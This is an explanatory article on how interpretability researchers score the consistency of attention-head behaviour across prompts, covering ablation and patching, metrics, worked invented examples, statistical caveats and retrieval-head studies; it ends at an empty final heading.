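# Consistency scores for attention heads across prompts

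## Attention heads, prompt sets and ablation

A consistency score measures how regularly an attention head shows some behaviour, or has some effect, over a set of prompts, but it has no standard definition. Attention heads are small parallel units inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, and they move information from one part of a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, use these scores when deciding whether a head's behaviour justifies a label such as "name copier".

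Evidence about a head often starts with one example. The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", and GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 heads, predicts it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced that answer back through the model and found, among other things, three heads in the late layers that push the prediction towards "Mary". If removing one head weakens the preference for "Mary" on this sentence, the head may copy names in every sentence of this kind, it may matter here only because of some quirk of the wording, or it may do several unrelated jobs, of which this is one. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to test many prompts of the same kind and some of other kinds.

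Some attention heads do several jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for a single task, working out the width of a line of text. For that task, the head attends from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also links the two pieces of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". A researcher who tested the head only on line-breaking prompts could have found it perfectly dependable but would have missed its other jobs.

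### What a head computes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer adds another vector to each token's vector. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the last token into a score for every possible next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break a head's contribution into steps. The head multiplies the vector xⱼ of each token j by a matrix W_V, which gives a "value" vector: the content on offer at that token. It also computes an attention pattern A, by comparing a "query" vector from each token with "key" vectors from the tokens it can look at. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i pays to token j, and the shares for any one token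 add up to 1. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix W_O, the output projection. In one line, what the head writes at token i is

h(x)ᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

and the model adds this vector to the residual stream at token i.

In the Mary sentence, the model makes its prediction at the final "to". If a head there puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary", 0.1 on "John", and spreads the remaining 0.3 over other tokens, the mixture is mostly Mary's value vector. If W_V and W_O together turn a name's representation into an output that makes the model more likely to predict that name, the head has copied "Mary" to the final "to". Wang and colleagues describe three late-layer heads that work this way, which they call Name Mover Heads. On average, these heads give 0.59 of their attention to the correct name.

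Different matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies from there, so a researcher can study the two separately. The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs are added together, so removing a head means taking one term out of the sum. Later layers then receive a slightly different total and may respond to the change.

### Three records of one head on one prompt

For a given head and prompt, a researcher can record where the head attends, what it writes, and how ablating it changes the model's output. A consistency score can be based on any of these.

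Attention is the easiest to collect, because an ordinary run of the model already produces it. Measuring what a head writes takes a little more work. Wang and colleagues compared each Name Mover's output with the direction in the residual stream that raises a given name's score. The more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81 over 500 examples). They also tested copying by passing the representation of a name through the head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended to that name alone, and checking whether the name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95% of the time for the Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

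Two other heads in the same circuit, which Wang and colleagues call Negative Name Mover Heads, attend to names much as the Name Movers do but write in the opposite direction, so they make the correct name less likely. Both groups would score high on a measure of how often a head attends to the correct name, so attention alone can be misleading about what a head does.

Removing a head tests whether the output causally depends on it, which the other two records do not show. But GPT-2 small has backup heads that supply the name only after a researcher has knocked out the regular Name Movers, so the loss from removing the Name Movers is smaller than their normal contribution.

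### Measuring the change in the output

The model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers usually measure a head's effect with one of two quantities.

*Log-probability*, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. If removing a head lowers the log-probability by 0.69 nats, the probability of the correct answer halves.

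*Logit difference* is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this kind. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Logit difference and log-probability can give different results for the same model. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of those sentences, yet the right name's average probability was only 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". Logit difference leaves out those other words, so it doesn't detect a head that only makes names in general more likely, while log-probability does. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust logit difference most when metrics disagree, but they warn that it can rise simply because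 an intervention has lowered the wrong answer's logit. Log-probability barely changes once the correct answer is the model's top guess, even if the model becomes much more confident.

Plain probability is a poor basis for a consistency score. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. So a head that contributes the same amount to the logit on every prompt can look inconsistent when scored in probabilities.

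### Ablation and patching

*Zero ablation* sets a head's output to zero, runs the model again and measures how much worse the model performs. The method is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's average output as a sort of constant.

*Mean ablation* replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the part of the output that varies from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues chose it after zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so that the replacement kept the grammar but lost the information that one name appears twice. The two ablations sometimes give different results for the same head.

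*Activation patching* replaces a head's output in one run of the model with its output from a run on a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs: one on a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), one on a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"), and one on the corrupted prompt with a single component's output restored from the clean run. If the answer in the third run moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris", that component carried something that matters for the answer. They usually rescale the logit difference so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

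A coding error can invalidate an ablation and go unnoticed. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing ablation code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's final output. The output projection has mixed the heads by that point, so the slice contains only part of each head's output. The code should have zeroed the slice just before the projection. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the head effects measured with the wrong method had almost no correlation with those from the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A consistency score computed with the faulty code could still have been high.

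Patching is more selective than ablation because it only picks up what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the components that process the landmark. If it is the same sentence in Italian, patching finds the components that track the language and may miss the factual recall. Patching clean outputs into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted outputs into a clean run tests whether the model needs that component. Corrupting one of two heads has no visible effect if either can produce the behaviour alone, and restoring one has no visible effect if the behaviour requires both.

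Even the method of corrupting a prompt affects which heads appear important. On the Mary-and-John task, Zhang and Nanda either swapped the repeated name for the other name or added random noise to its representation. The two methods identified different sets of heads as important, whichever metric they used. A head's score over a prompt set therefore depends on the intervention and the metric as well as on the head.

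### Regularity, size and specificity

Calling a head "consistent" can run together three separate questions.

*Regularity* is whether a head's behaviour recurs from prompt to prompt. An average doesn't show this, because an average drop of 0.5 nats over ten prompts might mean 0.5 on each, or 5 nats on one prompt and nothing on the other nine. Evidence of regularity is also limited to the kinds of prompts tested. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects, so a head that scores well on them is consistent across names and objects, but has been tested on only a few sentence structures. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching results do not carry over to prompts outside the distribution tested.

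Effect size measures how much the output changes when a head is removed. If removing a head lowers the log-probability by a hundredth of a nat on every prompt, the effect is perfectly consistent, but the head hardly matters. Removing almost any head may do some harm, so matched random heads provide a baseline for judging whether an effect is large.

*Specificity* is the extent to which a head's removal affects only the target task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, measures it by taking the damage that removing the head does to the target family of prompts and subtracting the largest damage it does to any other family. The result depends heavily on which other families are included. Anthropic's line-width head might look specialised when compared on translation prompts, but much less so on a page of eighteenth-century dates.

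Even when removing a head has a large and regular effect across prompts, the effect may not be specific to one task. Huang found five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal hurt word copying on new prompts far more than removing random heads did. The evidence that the harm was specific to copying was weak, and it got weaker in a larger rerun.

Researchers have not agreed on a formula for combining these questions into one number, or even on how to measure regularity alone. Quirke notes that the usual combination of probes (simple classifiers that test what information a head's output contains), patching and ablation has no community-agreed validation protocol. There is even less agreement on consistency scores, because researchers use "consistency" to mean quite different things. *CateKV* (2026), a method for speeding up models on long inputs, calls a head consistent when successive tokens within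 one input attend to mostly the same few positions. In *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), a study of image-text models, the score counts how many of five text descriptions of a head fit a single concept. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention patterns on the same prompts across retrained copies of a model.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to measuring regularity across prompts. It labels heads by their attention statistics and finds that the labels agree across different samples of inputs for 77–87% of heads. Agreement this high shows that the labels are fairly stable, but not whether ablating the heads would hurt the model's performance.

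Whether a head counts as consistent can depend heavily on what the researcher varies. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted a multiplier between 0 and 1 to each head's output to find which heads help a model with a task, and repeated the fit from ten random starting points. On syntax tasks in four Llama models, roughly 70% of heads counted as helpful in at least one of the ten fits, but only 0.7% to 1.5% did in all ten. The models and tasks were the same in every fit, so most of these heads were helpful only in combination with the other heads that a particular fit had kept.

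## Computing a consistency score: three heads on eight prompts

The simplest consistency scores vary only the prompt and keep the model, intervention and metric fixed. The table below gives invented results for three heads on eight prompts for one task. Each number is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats, caused by ablating the head. A positive number means the head was helping. The last column is the head's average effect on control prompts from other tasks.

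| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Control mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| B | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

A drop of 0.10 nats reduces the answer's probability by about 10%, a drop of 0.5 by 39%, and a drop of 3.2 by 96%. Head A has a small effect on every prompt. Head B has a very large effect on prompt 1 and almost none on the others. Head C has a sizable effect on every prompt, but its effect on other tasks is almost as large.

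With only three rows, you can see this by reading across. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a real prompt set may have hundreds of prompts, so researchers use summary numbers. Here are five common ones for the same data.

| Score | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect (nats) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Share of positive effects | 8/8 | 2/8 | 8/8 |
| Mean ÷ standard deviation | 7.6 | 0.35 | 6.6 |
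| Share above 0.5 nats | 0/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| Target minus control (nats) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Each head comes out on top, or ties for the top, on at least one score.

### Mean, sign and spread

The mean effect is the sum of the eight drops divided by eight. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's effect on one prompt as a random variable, so the mean over a prompt set is only an estimate of the average over all prompts of that kind. Head B's mean of 0.40 is a poor estimate because it comes entirely from prompt 1, and the other seven effects average zero. The median, which is the middle value once the effects are in order, shows this problem because it is 0 for B, compared with 0.10 for A and 0.5 for C.

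The share of positive effects is the fraction of prompts on which the drop is above zero. It separates B from the other two but doesn't depend on effect size, so A and C both score 8/8 even though C's effects are five times as large.

Dividing the mean by the standard deviation compares a head's typical effect with how much that effect varies. If eᵢ is the effect on prompt i, ē is the mean and n is the number of prompts, then

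s = √( Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)² / (n − 1) )

consistency = ē / s

For Head A, the squared deviations add up to 0.0012. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives s ≈ 0.013, and dividing the mean effect of 0.10 by s gives a score of about 7.6. For Head B, the squared deviations add up to 8.98, with 7.84 from prompt 1 alone, so s ≈ 1.13 and the score is 0.35. Head C has s ≈ 0.076 and scores 6.6. As a rough guide, if the effects follow a bell curve, a score of 2 means that about 98% of them are positive.

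This score has no units, so if every effect of Head A were a hundred times smaller, Head A would still score 7.6, higher than Head C.

A head can also score lower because it is more useful on some prompts. A fourth head with an effect of 1 nat on seven prompts and 9 nats on the eighth would have a larger effect than Head C on every prompt. But its mean would be 2 and its standard deviation 2.8, giving a score of 0.71. The share of positive effects or the smallest effect in the set would better show whether a head reliably helps.

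Many papers report the inverse of this ratio, the coefficient of variation, s / |ē|, where a low value means a consistent effect. Méloux and colleagues found values of about 0.5 for connections between components in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to a mean-to-spread score of about 2. The coefficient of variation becomes very large when the mean is close to zero and is undefined when the mean is exactly zero, as Head B's would be without prompt 1.

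Researchers can measure how much a head's attention varies across prompts instead of how much its effects vary. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) subtracts a head's average attention pattern from its pattern on each input and averages the squared differences. The paper uses this score to find heads whose attention a fixed pattern could replace, and cautions that it does not measure functional importance. The score also depends on how concentrated the attention is. A head that spreads its attention over a thousand tokens gives each a tiny share, so those shares can change only slightly in absolute terms.

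Two other uses of the word "consistency" can cause confusion. *CateKV* also computes a coefficient of variation, but over token positions within one input, where a *high* value marks attention that stays on a few tokens. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) describes "consistency heads" that compare numbers in a worked arithmetic solution and attend strongly where the digits match.

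### Thresholds and near-zero effects

A consistency score can account for effect size by counting only effects above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, Head A scores 0/8, Head B 1/8 and Head C 2/8. C's score seems low for a head that removes more than 30% of the answer's probability on every prompt, but four of its effects are exactly 0.5, and the rule "above 0.5" excludes them. Under the rule "at least 0.5", C scores 6/8, and with a threshold of 0.35 it scores 8/8. Exact ties are rare in real data, but when effects cluster near the threshold, a small change in the threshold can also change the score a lot.

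Head A is just as sensitive to the threshold, scoring 8/8 at 0.05 and 0/8 at 0.15. Researchers who report the share of prompts above a threshold should therefore show it for several thresholds, or choose the threshold before looking at the results.

The share of positive effects is itself a threshold count, with the threshold at zero, and many heads have effects very close to zero. Five of Head B's effects are exactly 0 in the table. If rounding error in the computer's arithmetic turned each of them into 0.001, B's share would jump from 2/8 to 7/8 even though the head's behavior hadn't changed. If the error turned them into −0.001 instead, the head would appear to do harm on those five prompts.

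It helps to ignore effects too small to distinguish from those of an arbitrary head. When Huang drew random groups of five heads from GPT-2 small, one group in twenty had a mean effect of about 0.11 nats or more on word copying. On that task, an effect as small as Head A's would not stand out, even if it were consistent across prompts.

Counting wrong answers applies the same kind of hidden threshold. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every prompt. Ablating Head C lowers that to about 0.55 on a typical prompt, so the correct answer is still the model's top choice and accuracy does not change. Ablating Head B lowers the probability on prompt 1 to about 0.04, which very likely produces an error. If we score heads by how many answers change, B looks more important than C. This is a reason to compute the score from log-probabilities even when we care about whether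 the model answers correctly.

### Subtracting the control effect

To measure specificity, a researcher subtracts the mean effect on control prompts from the mean effect on target prompts:

specificity = ē(target) − ē(control)

Subtracting 0.48 nats from head C's effect of 0.50 leaves only 0.02. Head C might do something that every prediction depends on, or removing it might just disturb the later layers. Head A's effect stays at 0.10 nats.

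Head B has the best specificity, 0.35 nats, which shows that subtracting a control does not account for irregularity across prompts. The standard error of B's target mean (s/√n) is about 0.40 nats, which is larger than the specificity, so a different set of eight prompts could easily have given a value near zero.

Heads like C are common in real models. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. As a control, Saha Roy took places in the model's written reasoning where it was not writing a code, picked a random letter at each, and measured how much each head affected the model's preference for that letter. There was no decision to explain at these places, yet 309 of the model's 1,600 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 had a significant negative one, after correction for testing so many heads.

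Saha Roy therefore ranked heads by their effect at real decisions minus their effect at these control positions. Without the subtraction, the ranking of "decision heads" would have included many that affect almost any prediction. As a check, Saha Roy compared one half of the control positions with the other half in the same way and found no significant heads.

An average over several control tasks can hide one task where the head has a large effect. Quirke's measure avoids this by subtracting the largest control effect instead of the mean.

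### How often a head ranks near the top

Some researchers score ranks instead of effects. On each prompt they order all the heads by effect and note which ones make the top k. The top-k recurrence rate is the share of prompts on which a head makes the list:

R(h) = (number of prompts on which head h is in the top k) / n

If A, B and C were the only heads and k were 1, Head C would score 7/8, Head B 1/8 and Head A 0/8. Head A scores zero despite its perfect regularity because another head has a larger effect on every prompt. Head C scores high even though its effect is general, so recurrence needs a control, just as the mean does. The list also contains k heads for every prompt, including prompts on which no head matters.

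Some heads will recur by luck. If the top five of 144 heads were drawn at random on each prompt, a given head would make the list on 5/144, or about 3.5%, of prompts. Its number of appearances over eight prompts would follow a binomial distribution, with about a 0.2% chance of three or more. Across 144 heads, that gives an average of about 0.3 heads with three or more appearances. One such head would therefore be mildly surprising, and several would be strong evidence against pure luck. Two appearances mean very little, because about four heads would appear twice by chance.

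A score above this chance level shows only that the ranking is not random. Some heads write large outputs on every prompt, so they will appear on the list more often than others on any task. A head's recurrence rate on control prompts is a stricter baseline.

Saha Roy gives an example from an earlier version of the method, which scored each head by how closely its output pointed towards the average representation of a note's correct codes. One head in layer 27 was in the top 20 on 42 of 100 notes, when chance alone would put a head there on about one. But when Saha Roy measured its effect on the model's choice of a code's first letter, relative to the control positions, that head ranked only 128th out of 1,600. Its repeated high scores reflected a correlation that had little bearing on the model's decision.

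The choice of k can also change which heads look regular. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) records how often heads are active on instruction prompts and compares their activity at different attention cut-offs. The patterns at k = 1 and k = 2 overlapped only moderately and differed more in later layers, while those at k = 2 and k = 3 were more alike.

### Whether the whole ranking repeats

A split-half rank correlation measures how well a ranking holds up on new prompts. The researcher divides the prompt set in two, ranks all the heads by mean effect in each half, and compares the two rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's ρ. With H heads and no ties,

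ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( H(H² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a head's two ranks. The value is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is exactly reversed.

Splitting the invented table into prompts 1–4 and prompts 5–8 gives heads A, B and C means of 0.105, 0.825 and 0.50 in the first half, and 0.095, −0.025 and 0.50 in the second. The order from highest to lowest mean changes from B, C, A to C, A, B. The rank differences for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 6, and ρ is −0.5. Head B falls from first to last because the second half doesn't include prompt 1.

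One unreliable head greatly lowers the correlation among three heads but barely changes it among 144. If one of the 144 fell from 1st place to 72nd and every head in between moved up by one, ρ would still be 0.99. If the most and least important heads traded places, it would be 0.92. Huang reports 0.974 for the heads of GPT-2 small, which is good evidence that the order as a whole repeats, but not that any one head's rank does. To check one head, a researcher has to compare its rank or effect in the two halves.

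For a short list of important heads, the Jaccard index is a more direct measure. It divides the number of heads that two lists share by the number that appear on either. Méloux and colleagues use it to assess circuits, the sets of connected components behind a behaviour. They propose an average of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable across resampled prompts. Two lists of five heads that share four score only 4/6, or 0.67, so to average 0.8 with lists this short, most resamples would have to give the same five heads.

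### How much eight prompts can show

A head that scores 8/8 could still fail to help on more than a third of all prompts of this kind. If the head's effect is positive on a share p of those prompts, the chance of eight positives in eight independent prompts is p⁸. The lower limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is the p at which that chance is 2.5%. Solving p⁸ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.63. For head B's 2/8, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.65. A researcher would need 72 positives out of 72 to raise the lower limit for a perfect score to 0.95.

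Testing more heads also makes a perfect score by luck more likely. If each effect were equally likely to be positive or negative, a head would have a 1 in 256 chance of scoring 8/8, so 144 heads would produce about 0.6 perfect scores on average. The most consistent head in the model will therefore probably look a little better than it is, and a researcher can check it on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

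A head that does nothing for the task may have effects of the same sign across prompts more often than a coin flip would predict. In Saha Roy's early method, a head's score kept the same sign within a note 81.5% of the time even when there was nothing to find, because each head's output tends to point consistently towards or away from any fixed direction. If irrelevant heads had positive effects on 80% of prompts, about 17% of them would score 8/8, which could mean two dozen heads in a model with 144.

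Statistical significance does not solve this, because it answers a different question. The t-statistic for a head's mean effect is

t = ē / (s / √n) = √n × (ē / s)

With eight prompts, a t above about 2.4 is significant at the usual 5% level. Head A has a t of 21.6, Head C 18.7 and Head B 1.0. But t contains the factor √n, so it grows with the number of prompts. Suppose Head B's pattern continued over 800 prompts, with a large effect on one prompt in eight. Its mean divided by its standard deviation would be about 0.38, much as before, but its t would be 10.7. That would be very strong evidence that B's average effect is above zero, even though B would still do nothing useful on most prompts. Using t-statistics or p-values as consistency scores therefore doesn't allow a fair comparison of heads across prompt sets of different sizes.

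### Prompts from the same template

These calculations all treat the prompts as independent, but prompts built from the same sentence template share most of their wording, including any quirk that a head responds to.

Suppose prompts 1–4 come from one template and 5–8 from another, and a head has an effect of 0.5 nats on each of the first four and none on the rest. Its share of positive effects is 4/8, but that score doesn't show that all four positive effects come from the same template. Separate scores within and between templates make this visible. The within-template score is the share of positive effects among one template's prompts, here 4/4 for the first template and 0/4 for the second. The between-template score is the share of templates whose average effect is positive, here 1/2.

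Statisticians often express the loss of information as an effective number of prompts:

n_eff = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) r )

where m is the number of prompts per template and r is the correlation between the effects of two prompts from the same template. With two templates of four prompts and r = 0.5, eight prompts are worth about 3.2. A hundred prompts in five templates, with the same correlation, are worth only about 9.5. If prompts within a template always behaved identically, Head A's 8/8 would really be 2/2, and the lower limit of its interval would drop from 0.63 to 0.16.

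Bertolazzi and colleagues worked with eight templates of simple arithmetic problems and used thousands of prompts from each. They looked for the connections that models rely on to spot an error. After finding the important ones separately for each template, they scored every connection by the share of the eight templates in which it appeared:

f(e) = (1/8) × (number of templates whose circuit contains connection e)

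The same formula works for heads. A cut-off of 1/8 keeps every connection found in at least one template, while 8/8 keeps only those found in all of them. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, the best cut-off depended on the kind of error. When the mistake was in the final answer, the 53 connections found in all eight templates reproduced the full model's behaviour almost perfectly. A cut-off of 5/8, which kept 245 connections, gave the best balance when the mistake was in the sum itself.

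Error bars should also account for the grouping. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) measures two heads on every prompt, and because the two heads' measurements are correlated, its bootstrap draws whole prompts and keeps each prompt's measurements together. For templated data, the equivalent is to draw whole templates. This requires a reasonable number of templates. With only two, each resample contains the first template twice, the second twice, or one of each, and an interval built from three possible outcomes means very little.

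## Retrieval heads: how often a head copies from the context

Some consistency scores need no ablation. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted how often a head attends to a word in a long text as the model copies that word into its answer. They called heads that do this often "retrieval heads".

### The needle test

Wu and colleagues adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test. In this test, the researcher inserts a short sentence (the needle) into a long text about something else (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. In their running example, the needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the question asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco. The model reads the text and the question, then writes an answer one token at a time.

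At each token the model writes, the researcher checks where every head is attending. A head gets credit if its highest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle and that token is the one the model is writing. When the model writes "sandwich", a head gets credit if it attends most to "sandwich" in the needle, but not if it attends most to "Dolores", or if it gives "sandwich" 30% of its attention and another token 31%.

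Wu and colleagues used three needles, each with its own question and haystack, and checked by hand that the model couldn't answer from memory. They tested each needle at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and at 10 depths from the start of the text to the end, for a total of 600 tests per model.

### Retrieval score and activation frequency

If rᵢ is the share of the needle's tokens that a head copies in test i, and n is the number of tests, then

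retrieval score = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ

activation frequency = (number of tests with rᵢ > 0) / n

Here are three invented heads in five tests with a ten-token needle. The numbered columns show how many tokens each head copied.

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Retrieval score | Activation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.90 | 5/5 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 5/5 |
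| F | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1/5 |

Heads E and F have the same retrieval score, although E copied a small part of the needle every time and F copied the whole needle once. Activation frequency distinguishes E from F, but not E from D. The retrieval score can never exceed the activation frequency. Dividing the retrieval score by the activation frequency gives the average share of the needle that a head copies when it is active: 0.9 for D, 0.2 for E and 1.0 for F.

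Wu and colleagues interpret a large gap between the two scores, like Head E's, as a sign that a head responds only to particular tokens or contexts. In their tests, some heads were active over the whole San Francisco sentence and others only over a phrase such as "in Dolores Park".

Activation frequency also depends on the length of the needle, because a longer needle gives a head more chances to copy a token. A head that copied each token independently with probability 0.1 would be active in about 65% of tests with a ten-token needle and 96% of tests with a thirty-token needle. Its expected retrieval score would be 0.1 in both cases.

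Wu and colleagues counted a head as a retrieval head if its retrieval score was above 0.1. In the models they tested, about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% never copied a needle token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with further training on long texts, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1, meaning they copied at least one token in every context tested. Yi-6B-200K, a long-context model from the Chinese company 01.AI, had 36 such heads.

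"Every context" covers many lengths and depths but only three needles, so the 600 tests are far from independent in the sense of the previous section. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly address this in the conference version of the same paper, where they report that increasing the number of needles from 10 to 100 did not change which heads they detected in Mistral 7B.

### Masking the copying heads

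To test whether the model depends on these heads, Wu and colleagues masked the ones with the highest retrieval scores and reran the needle test with new needles. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 with the top 20 heads masked, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were masked. Masking about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of the total, brought every model they tested below 50.

The kind of error changed as the researchers masked more heads. At first the model recalled only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. Later it made up an answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. This fits the idea that several heads each carry part of the sentence and can partly replace one another. But the researchers masked heads in groups, in order of retrieval score, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of any single head. It also doesn't compare heads that are always active with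 those that are active only sometimes.

The same heads also matter for other tasks. Masking the top 100 retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lowered its score on questions about recent news articles from about 55 to 32.3, while masking 100 random heads left it at about 55. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model solved 45.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. Masking 100 retrieval heads cut that to 2.0%, while masking 100 random heads cut it to 21.3%. In the failed solutions, the model often lost track of numbers given in the problem.

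Wu and colleagues also report that masking made little difference when the model had to answer without written reasoning, which they attribute to the model using stored knowledge. GSM8K provides very little evidence for this, because the intact model solved only 2.5% of the problems that way, so its accuracy could hardly fall. MMLU, a set of exam questions, provides better evidence. Accuracy was 57% with no heads masked and 54% with 100 masked, whether the masked heads were retrieval heads or random ones.

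### Scoring each position separately

An average over 10 depths can hide a depth at which a head fails. In *Expert Heads*, a different team (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) computed activation frequency separately for each position of the relevant documents. They took 5,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires two documents, and mixed those two with eight irrelevant ones. Moving the relevant pair through nine positions gave 45,000 inputs per model.

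They also changed what counts as activation. A head is active on an input if it attends more to both relevant documents than to any irrelevant one, whether or not the model copies anything. An "expert head" must be active on more than 60% of the questions and rank in the top 10% of active heads for attention to the relevant documents, and it must do both at all nine positions.

The all-positions rule is stricter than averaging across positions. A head active on 95% of questions at eight positions and 30% at the ninth would average 88% but still fail. Only 18 heads passed in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 12 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

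The expert heads were active more often when the model answered correctly. Wu, Qu and colleagues also used a vote among five of these heads, based on their attention while the model wrote its answer, to pick the two documents that mattered. With the Llama model on HotpotQA, 90.7% of the picks were correct, compared with 66.3% when the same model was asked to rank the documents directly. The heads' attention is therefore a good guide to the relevant text, though not a test of causal effect.

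### Scoring each token separately

Which heads copy also changes from one token of an answer to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying test at each step of the answer instead of averaging over the needle. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The Jaccard index between the sets of heads active at consecutive steps averaged only 0.28.

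Lin and colleagues then compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the 20 that copied most often overall. The Jaccard index averaged 0.35 for this model, and the averages across five models ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. A low value can still mean substantial overlap, because the index for 13 active heads can't exceed 13/20, or 0.65, even if all 13 are on the list.

With a fixed list of 100 heads, the index fell to 0.124, close to the maximum of about 0.13 possible with 13 active heads. Nearly all the heads that copied at a typical step must therefore have been on the list. A pool of about 100 heads seems to do most of the copying, with different members active at different tokens. Lin and colleagues instead take the fall as evidence that the active heads are not simply rotating within a larger fixed pool.

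In their masking experiment, the researchers ran the model once at each step to see which heads were copying, then masked those heads and generated the token again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. The comparison favours the heads masked at each step, since the researchers had just picked them for attending to the right token. Even so, the experiment shows that a head with a low activation frequency can be important for the few tokens it copies.

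### Heads that retrieve without copying

The copying test doesn't measure whether a head finds the right passage before the model starts to write. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) scores heads by how much the question's tokens attend to the relevant passage. The scoring needed only 70 examples, from a dataset of questions about long chat histories.

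In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also among the top 32 by copying. Masking the 32 question-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though they were selected on the needle test itself and the question-focused heads were selected on different data. This result counts against treating activation frequency as a measure of importance.

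*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. In models that read both text and images, masking retrieval heads throughout a run did far more harm than masking them only while the model wrote its answer. Part of the retrieval must therefore happen while the model is still reading the text and the question, before it copies anything.

Different measures can select entirely different heads. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads for sorting search results by relevance. Its top eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B include three of the top eight question-focused heads but none of the top eight copying heads.

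### Synthetic and real data

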